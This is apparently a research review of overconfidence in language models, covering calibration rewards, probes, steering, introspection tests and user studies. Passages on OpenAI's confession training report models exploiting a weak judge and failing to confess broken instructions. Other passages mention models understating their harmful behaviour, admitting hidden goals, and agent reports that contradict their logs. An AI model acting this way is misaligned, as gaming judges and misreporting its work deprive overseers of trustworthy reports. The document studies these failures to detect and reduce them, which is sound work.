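A reviewer can also ignore the agent's confidence and check its report against its log. Yang and colleagues built a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra to do this claim by claim, guided by the types of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the claims that their annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. When they gave the same model the same material and only asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. The annotators came from the team that designed the tool, so an outside test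 might give lower figures. The method also depends on what the log contains. If an agent misreads a task and tests only its misreading, its report can be false even though the log shows many passing tests.

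## Experiments that change training, chat format or prompts

Tests of released models show how overconfident they are but reveal little about the cause, because two models usually differ in size, training data and much else. Researchers can get closer to a cause by changing one thing, such as the reward in training or the place where an answer appears in a conversation, and measuring the effect on the model's confidence. A change that makes confidence more accurate is also a possible remedy. Its value depends on whether it works on unfamiliar subjects, how much it lowers the accuracy of the model's answers, and whether the model accepts valid corrections more readily. Most of these experiments used small open models.

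### Reward models that prefer a high number

The theory that post-training teaches models to sound certain depends on whether reward models, which stand in for human raters, give confident replies higher rewards. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of replies from a standard test set for reward models. In one version, the two replies were identical except that one had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply the high one, the reward models ranked the worse reply first much more often than they did without scores.

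Because the texts were identical, only the number can explain the preference. But the experiment tested a number at the end of a reply, not a confident tone, and it doesn't show that human raters share the preference. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data rarely contain such scores, so the models probably learned the preference from something else, perhaps confident phrasing.

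They then used reinforcement learning to test whether the bias carries over to the language model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
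|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary reward model | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Retrained reward model | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted reward | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Llama 3's calibration error in 9 of the 12 combinations of question set and prompt that Leng and colleagues tested, although they describe it as harmful to calibration. When some training prompts also asked for a confidence score, the biased reward model scored that number too, and calibration error was higher than under ordinary training in 9 of the 12 combinations. The model's confidence then gave almost no indication of whether it was right. The differences for a second model, Mistral-7B, were smaller and less consistent.

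The last two rows of the table are their remedies. For the first, they retrained the reward model to prefer a high score on a good reply and a low score on a bad one. For the second, they left the reward model alone and changed how training used its output:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the reply without its confidence number, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence. Suppose the average is 1. A reply that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% and 1.2 if it states 10%. A reply that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and +0.8 at 10%.

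This discourages confidence in bad replies, but it doesn't reward the model for stating its true chance of being right. The reward is linear in s, so stating 100% maximizes it whenever the expected score is even slightly above average. A reply counts as good if the reward model scores it highly, whether or not it is true. On CommonsenseQA, the second remedy cut calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 without improving AUROC, so the model's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy but no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

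The benefit may not carry over to other questions. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested both remedies on trivia questions from TriviaQA and measured calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.35 for Meta's standard Llama 3 assistant. The paper promotes a rival method, so an independent test would be better evidence.

### Separating post-training from the chat format

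Researchers who compare a model before and after post-training usually change both the network and the format of its input. The post-trained model receives text in a chat format, with markers that show which parts come from the user and which from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of these changes by also running the post-trained models without the chat format. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and measured the token probabilities of the four answer options on MMLU questions.

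Average calibration error was 0.06 before post-training, 0.19 after it, and 0.22 with the chat format added. Post-training accounted for most of the increase, though it also raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The split varied between models, and for the smaller Llama model the chat format added almost as much error as post-training did.

This experiment doesn't identify which part of post-training makes calibration worse. Leng and colleagues' biased reward models are one candidate, but their experiment studied stated confidence, whereas this one measured token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly for their confidence, and post-training again made calibration worse on average.

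### The same answer from the model or the user

The chat format also lets researchers change who appears to have given an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, then asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options of every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and the model would not have chosen most of them.

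They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true", a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
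| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Chosen phrase | 27 points | 22 points |

The paper's headline claim, "up to 26% higher confidence", refers to the 26.8-point average for phrases, so the difference is in percentage points. If a model has 40% confidence in an answer from the user, a 26-point rise takes it to 66%, whereas a relative increase of 26% would take it only to about 50%. "Up to" is also misleading, because the effect on phrases in individual models ranged from 2.5 to 46 points. The average differences were smaller, at 8 to 20 points, on three further tests that covered school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options.

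The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, equivalent rewordings changed confidence in fixed answers by 4 to 8 points on average. Wording alone might therefore explain the smallest difference for GPT-5.2, but probably not the larger ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models trust an answer in their own turn because they would have given a different one if they didn't trust it. This would be reasonable if the models had chosen the answer, but the researchers had inserted it. They also argue that the result is the opposite of sycophancy, since the models trusted the user's answers less. But the user in these prompts never claims to believe the answer, so the models had no user opinion to agree with.

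Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated their harmful behaviour when asked what they themselves would do, but most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general.

The own-answer effect suggests that developers can improve calibration by putting the model's answer into a user's message and asking there how confident the model is in it. On MMLU this lowered average calibration error from 0.61 to 0.43 for confidence given as a percentage and from 0.50 to 0.24 for confidence given as a phrase. The method requires a second request but no training, and it can't reduce accuracy because the model has already answered.

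Part of the gain may be due to the test, because when three-quarters of the answers are wrong, anything that makes a model less confident will tend to improve its calibration. In ordinary use the model has chosen the answer and is often right, so the same reduction could help less or even make it underconfident. Calibration error also fell on the three further tests, by 6 to 18 points on average, so the remedy is useful beyond exam questions with inserted answers. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the prompt helps a user find errors. The models also remained inconsistent when given the prompt. Only one of a question's four options can be right, but their average confidence in the four still added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure.

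### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers can also train confidence directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence, which is the quantity the Brier score averages:

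reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so the model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but about 0.24 if it states 95%. Under ordinary grading, its average score is 0.60 in both cases.

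An honest model's average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward covered only confidence, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence would lose 0.24 per question on average, while one that gave an absurd answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Adding the point for correctness raises the honest model's average to 0.36 and leaves the absurd answer at 0.

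Some penalties for inaccurate confidence don't work in this formula. The logarithmic penalty, a common alternative, grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. With it, the honest model would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the absurd answer would score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that their squared penalty avoids this problem, and that other penalties with an upper limit can be made to work too.

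Unlike Kalai and colleagues' scheme, this reward also applies to hedged answers. A model that is 30% sure can still give its best guess, and it gets the most reward by stating its confidence as 30%.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

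| Questions and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| New subjects, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| New subjects, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| New subjects, calibrated reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibrated reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. On new subjects, about half of the original error remained, and the model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another. AUROC was nearly as good on new subjects as on HotpotQA, so the model had learned something more general than how to spot a missing paragraph.

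The new method also told the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the calibrated reward contributed much more to the improvement. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained with the ordinary reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibrated reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

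A separate experiment on mathematics shows that better calibration can come with lower accuracy. Training with the calibrated reward lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. In one version, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples that included written analyses of uncertainty. On new subjects, this version had a calibration error of 0.18 instead of 0.25, but its accuracy was 44% instead of 51%.

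### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* uses the logarithmic penalty, which on its own would give the model an incentive to produce absurd answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by having the model answer first and then training only the confidence number that follows, so the model cannot increase its reward by changing its answer. They also cap the penalty, which would otherwise be infinite for a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

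Researchers trained a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA and tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions it had not trained on, CommonsenseQA and the medical set MedQA.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before training | 63% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA, after | 63% | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| MedQA, before | 51% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| MedQA, after | 52% | 0.11 | 0.66 |
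| CommonsenseQA, before | 69% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA, after | 72% | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Accuracy did not fall on any of the three. The training generalized well to medicine, but on CommonsenseQA the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones without becoming better calibrated. A developer who wanted to rely on the model's stated confidence in a new field would therefore have to measure its calibration again there. Training also lowered calibration error on TriviaQA to between 0.03 and 0.15 in four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results for larger models but have not tested any.

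Training raised the model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.59 to 0.86, although its answers were no more accurate. The model evidently had usable information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. This suggests that, at least for trivia, the original overconfidence was more a fault in reporting than a lack of self-knowledge.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

Training on confidence can also fail. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model that gave near-maximum confidence to almost everything, to state suitable confidence by training it on examples. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

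Cacioli pre-registered the experiment by publishing the plan and the rules for judging the outcome before collecting the results. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the plan kept a question only if the model's most common answer to it was right. The result was negative. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, and the model still gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, so the project had to stop under the published rules.

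Cacioli's explanation is convincing. The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which the model got wrong every time, and the model was supposed to learn to state low confidence from these examples. In nearly all the remaining examples, the stated confidence was 95%, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.77. In a control run that shuffled the confidence numbers among the questions, AUROC stayed at 0.50, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with the right number. Since the unfiltered version was not in the published plan, Cacioli calls it exploratory and says it needs replication. That version used one model and one training run.

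The rescued model almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 5%. It gave 95% for about half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for the other half, of which 22% were right. Its average confidence was about 50%, which matched its accuracy, so it was no longer overconfident overall. But it was still overconfident in the answers it rated 95% and underconfident in those it rated 5%.

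Accuracy again fell to 50%. The filter was meant to protect accuracy by keeping wrong answers out of the training examples, but accuracy fell by the same amount without it, so those wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. The drop also makes the higher AUROC harder to interpret. The model may have learned to judge its answers better, or its new answers may be easier to judge.

On MMLU questions, which were not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, a surprisingly large gain for training on confidence in trivia. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format that needed a different program to read, which may explain part of the gain. Comparison with the shuffled model doesn't resolve this, because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable. The rescue therefore supports the diagnosis that confidence training needs examples of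 low confidence, but it doesn't show that this method is ready to use.

### Training a model to report its failures

Besides giving a percentage for its confidence in an answer, a model may need to report that it broke an instruction or took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to do this. After replying, the model is asked for a "confession" in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main reply, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a failure.

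In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on kinds of tasks that it had not seen in training and that were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of failures the model left unreported must be higher. If it failed in half of the cases, for example, it would have left about 9% of its failures unreported.

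Almost all the missed failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. This limits what confessions can do about overconfidence, since a model that is wrongly sure the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930 would not report an error. The method is better suited to the agents that detected signs of a problem but left them out of their reports.

OpenAI also deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main replies, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the separate reward for confessing honestly. In the follow-up *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect of training further and make a preliminary comparison between confessions and monitoring a model's written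 reasoning. They liken a confession to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can collect a reward for reporting itself and also keep the reward for its bad behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2026). They hypothesise that this will produce maximally honest confessions.

One reason for doubt is that admissions are easier to check than denials. A judge can look for an admitted shortcut in the record, but a false statement that everything went well may be as hard to check as the work itself. A more capable model might learn which omissions a judge will miss, and honesty would then no longer be the easiest way to earn the reward.

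Confessions do not prevent the failures they report, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same network that does the main task, so in theory it could make the model worse at that task. It instead trains the reporting in an add-on that stays switched off while the model works. It also describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. These models became more likely to admit to hidden goals in very different tests, so learning to admit errors can carry over to new situations. But admitting a mistake when asked is easier to fake than judging a correction, because a model could admit to errors it had not made.

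### Whether better confidence makes correction easier

None of these experiments reports a repair rate or a cave rate. The calibration rewards depend on a single question and answer, and no user objects afterwards, so the model gets no practice at weighing a correction.

There is some reason to expect that training a model to state accurate confidence would also make it easier to correct. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that lowers 99% confidence only to 83% would lower 60% confidence to 7%. A model whose inflated 99% had become an accurate 60% should therefore abandon the answer, if it uses its stated confidence when weighing the evidence. But training may have changed only the number it writes, especially in *Rewarding Doubt*, which leaves the answers unchanged. Even token probability only partly explained caving in Lee's experiments. Lower confidence could also raise the cave rate, since many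 of the answers a model gives with an accurate 60% confidence are right, and it could abandon those too.

Presenting the model's answer as someone else's might have a larger effect. Kumaran and colleagues' Gemma model changed its answer more than twice as often when its earlier answer was hidden. In a dispute, a developer could open a new conversation and ask the model to choose between the two answers without saying which was its own. That might help it accept 1932 as the year the bridge opened, but it might also make it abandon right answers more often.

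Damani and colleagues have published their models, which would allow a more direct test. A researcher could give the same prompt and the same valid and unfounded objections to the model trained on the ordinary reward and the one trained on the calibrated reward. Both models started from the same network and learned from the same questions, so a clear difference in their repair or cave rates would probably come from how they were trained to state confidence.

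## Studies of confidence inside the model

When a model states 99% confidence in a wrong answer, it may lack any information that distinguishes that answer from its correct ones, or it may have the information and fail to report it. In the first case, the model needs more knowledge or an outside check. In the second, a developer could try to fix how the model reports its confidence. The *Rewarding Doubt* experiment pointed to the second explanation, at least for trivia, and researchers can look for more direct evidence inside the network.

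### Probes and steering

A probe is a small formula that researchers train to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from the network's internal state. This state is the list of numbers the network holds for a token at a given layer. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If a list had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the weights were 2 and −1, the score would be 5. Researchers fit the weights on some questions and test them on others. A linear probe can compute very little by itself, so if it predicts well, the network has probably already computed the information.

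Cacioli trained linear probes on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right trivia answers from wrong ones. On the same questions, the probes had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84. The best probe used a middle layer at the last token of the answer.

A probe shows only that information is present, and the network may never use it. Steering tests for a causal effect by changing the internal state while the model runs. To steer confidence, researchers average the states in which a model goes on to state high confidence and subtract the average for low confidence. They then add a multiple of this difference, v:

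new state = old state + α × v

A positive α pushes towards high confidence and a negative α towards low confidence. If stated confidence rises and falls with α, the change along v affects the model's output.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. Separately, they asked how confident it was that it could answer the question, without letting it do so. One probe predicted the share of right answers from the internal state at the end of the prompt, and another predicted the stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80.

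The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible internal states. Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, like north and east, so that movement along one doesn't change position along the other. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A change along the confidence direction could therefore raise the model's stated confidence from 60% to 95% while barely altering the output of the accuracy probe.

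Two unrelated directions would have a similarity about this close to zero, since random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional internal state usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property and found that the angles between them were close to those between random sets. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its ability to predict stated confidence. The separation isn't complete, because the best-matched combinations from smaller sets of five directions still had a correlation of up to 0.40.

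The relationship also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions from differences between averages, the similarity reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. They call the second result "reasoning contamination". But in that second case the model had to give its confidence first, and they took the internal states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

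Steering changed Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 65% to 23% at the strongest negative setting and to 99% at the strongest positive one. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence changed much less on some question sets. Steering vectors taken from models before post-training also worked on the post-trained versions, so post-training had not removed the confidence direction.

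Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each mathematics question and steered the model's stated confidence to match it. Calibration error fell from 15 to 4 percentage points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. They describe this as an improvement of 4 to 7 times, but their figures work out at about 4 times for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

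The probe supplies all the new information in this method, so a developer could show its estimate to the user without steering the model. Steering is more valuable here as evidence of cause than as a remedy. The probe predicts an average over 50 attempts from a state that precedes the answer, so it measures how hard the question is for the model. It might rate a question about the year a bridge opened as hard, but its estimate would be the same whether the model then wrote 1930 or 1932.

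The gap between internal information and stated confidence also appears in forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) probed an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were right 70% of the time. The calibration error was 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. Such comparisons somewhat favour the probe because researchers fit it to known outcomes. Fitting the stated confidence to the same outcomes would improve its calibration too.

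### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They mainly studied a Qwen and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters each. The model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they measured how strongly the model preferred high ratings to low ones, then replaced the answer with the correct one and measured again. In some cases this preference fell sharply, even though the answer was now right. They used these cases to trace which components made the difference. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks that process each token separately.

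In Qwen2.5-3B, cutting 3,000 of about 528,000 connections between components removed 75% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings. Most of the ten highest-ranked components were the same for all three question sets.

Zhao and colleagues then steered these ten components away from high confidence, and calibration improved in every test. The same method worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where calibration error fell from 0.65 to 0.07 on one set of factual questions. Moderate steering improved calibration the most, and stronger steering usually made it worse again. The table compares steering with Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the stated confidence using a curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.

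| Model and questions | Calibration error before | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ordinary correction did better in all four cases, even though the steering column shows results for the best of several steering strengths. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat it, and they treat the improvement from steering as further evidence that these components cause high ratings. An overconfident model with a calibration error above 0.5 must be wrong on more than half the questions, so lowering its confidence on every answer is bound to help. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether steering made the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrating Overconfidence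 Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) tries to avoid lowering confidence in right answers by steering only when a probe signals a confident error.

The components seem to favour whatever the model itself answered. In a control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's answer, and the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 with the correct answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong one and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase. They conclude that the components are largely insensitive to correctness.

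This conclusion may not hold for the whole network, because they had set aside the wrong answers for which substituting the truth raised the model's confidence. When they traced those separately, none of the top ten components had appeared in the first top ten. Some parts of the network therefore do raise confidence when the right answer appears, at least on some questions.

### When the model computes its confidence

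Miao and Ungar studied confidence before the model answered. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied confidence in an answer already given, mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They asked whether the model computes its confidence only when someone requests it. They focused on the model's internal state at the line break immediately after the answer. That state can't depend on the later request for a rating, because the state at each token depends only on the text up to that point.

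Steering at the line break changed the confidence Gemma then stated, while steering at the next token had no effect on it. In another test, researchers copied the line-break state from a question Gemma answered with low confidence into one it answered with high confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised it.

Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the position where Gemma produces its rating from directly accessing the question and answer, which had no more effect than a control. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer as it writes it, store the result just afterwards and retrieve it when asked for a rating. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with 10% in the control, so this is probably not the only route. They found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B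 and, with some differences, in Magistral, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

The stored evaluation contains more than the answer's token probability. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break state explained 38%. But the extra content didn't make Gemma's ratings more accurate. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability.

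These experiments also show why probing should be paired with a causal test. Probes could extract information about confidence from the token after the line break too, but steering at that token had no effect.

### Detecting an error and acting on it

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stored evaluation helps Gemma catch mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. When shown its own answers and asked whether each was correct, it judged 98% of the right ones correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones. It then answered each question again, which raised its accuracy to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct.

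A probe on the line-break state predicted which errors Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best prediction from its stated confidence and token probabilities. The researchers had trained this probe to predict Gemma's verdict rather than the truth. Its success therefore means that the verdict was largely determined before anyone asked for it, but is little evidence of whether Gemma recognised the 68% of errors that it endorsed.

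The 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed provide better evidence of unreported information. Its stated confidence barely predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.52), while a probe did slightly better (0.61). In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.77. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the Gemma result, because it held after the researchers controlled for an estimate of whether the model knew the answer.

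Even a clear internal sign of an error may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic problems with two to four steps and had small Qwen and Llama models continue from it. A probe distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the corrupted problems, the probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model would recover from the error or give a wrong answer.

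Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger an instruction to recheck. This made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, much as a user's bare "that's wrong" can. On Llama-3.1-8B, generating several continuations and using the probe to choose among them corrected four answers and made none wrong, which is encouraging, but four is a very small number.

### How far self-reports reflect the model's state

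In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its Claude models can report on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts such a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and was not inferred from the model's own earlier text. The report should also rest on an internal representation of that state, though Lindsey's experiments could not show this directly.

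Lindsey used steering to inject concepts into a model's state. In one example, he took the difference between the model's states for text in capitals and for a control text, added that difference to the model's state, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting, and it reported the injection before its own words could have revealed the concept. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that the experimental setup is unlike ordinary use, and that the models may invent other details in their replies.

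A second experiment tested whether a model recognises an answer as its own. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal state before that word, the model described the word as intentional. A model may therefore treat a planted answer differently from one it chose, so experiments that plant answers in a model's turn call for caution.

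*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open models. Gemma 3 27B detected 11% of injections at one strength and never reported one when there was none. The version without post-training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo's developers publish a copy of the model from each training stage, and the ability appeared at the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Post-training can therefore improve one kind of self-report, although it made calibration worse in GPT-4 and several open models.

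The researchers found that no single direction could account for the detections. This counts against the simplest form of the objection that some injected concepts just make the model more likely to say yes to anything. They also found that Gemma says no by default. When they suppressed its tendency to refuse requests, the detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false reports rose from zero to 7%. Gemma's earlier denials were therefore poor evidence that the network had not registered the injected concepts.

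Stated confidence meets some of Lindsey's conditions. Kumaran and colleagues showed that it depends on an evaluation the model stores before anyone asks for a rating. But a model can report that evaluation faithfully and still be overconfident, because the evaluation itself favours many wrong answers. The probes in Gemma 3 4B suggest that other information in the network can track errors better than stated confidence does.

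A model's claim that it never makes mistakes is about all its answers. The model's internal state might contain an evaluation of its current answer, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it stores a record of how often it has been wrong.

### Whether confidence makes a model reject a correction

None of these experiments had a user present evidence against an answer. The steering test in *Room to Reconsider*, which nearly eliminated both caving and repair in Qwen3-4B, included an objection but no reason for it. Lee also tried instructing the model not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, the instruction barely changed the cave rate (7.3%, compared with 7.9% without it) or the repair rate (14.2%, compared with 13.4%). The model's internal state evidently affects whether it changes its answer, but Lee's experiment doesn't show that confidence is the part responsible.

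A researcher could use Kumaran and colleagues' method to test directly whether confidence makes a model refuse valid corrections. The researcher would steer the evaluation stored after the answer 1930 up or down, then show the model the newspaper report from 1932. If lowering the evaluation made the model accept more valid corrections, confidence would be one cause of refusal. If the model's stated confidence fell to 50% and it still dismissed the report, distrust of the user's evidence would be a more likely cause. The researcher would also have to measure the cave rate.

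Outside researchers can run this test only on open models, so only Google could run it on Gemini 3, which rejected Karpathy's evidence about the year. Most of the open models studied here have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and most of the questions used to study confidence were trivia, exam questions or mathematics.

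## Studies of the people who use and review these systems

An assistant's overconfident answer does harm mainly by influencing whether the user accepts, checks or overrules it. Users usually can't see the token probabilities, so they judge how likely the answer is to be right from its wording, length and fluency.

Reviewers who overestimate the reliability of confident replies can skip checks that are worth making. Suppose checking a reply costs $20 in reviewer time and always exposes an error, while a missed error costs $500. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. A reviewer who believes confident replies are right 98% of the time expects to lose only $10 by skipping the check. If they are right only 70% of the time, skipping it costs $150 on average.

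### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' token probabilities with 301 people's estimates of the chance that the models' answers were right. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

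In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. They overestimated the accuracy of all three models and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC of its token probabilities | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations evidently conveyed little of the information that the token probabilities gave about errors. One reason may be that, for the exam questions, the researchers took the model's most probable answer and asked for an explanation in a second request, so the model argued for the answer whether its probability had been 90% or 40%. Something similar can happen in an ordinary reply when the model gives its answer before justifying it.

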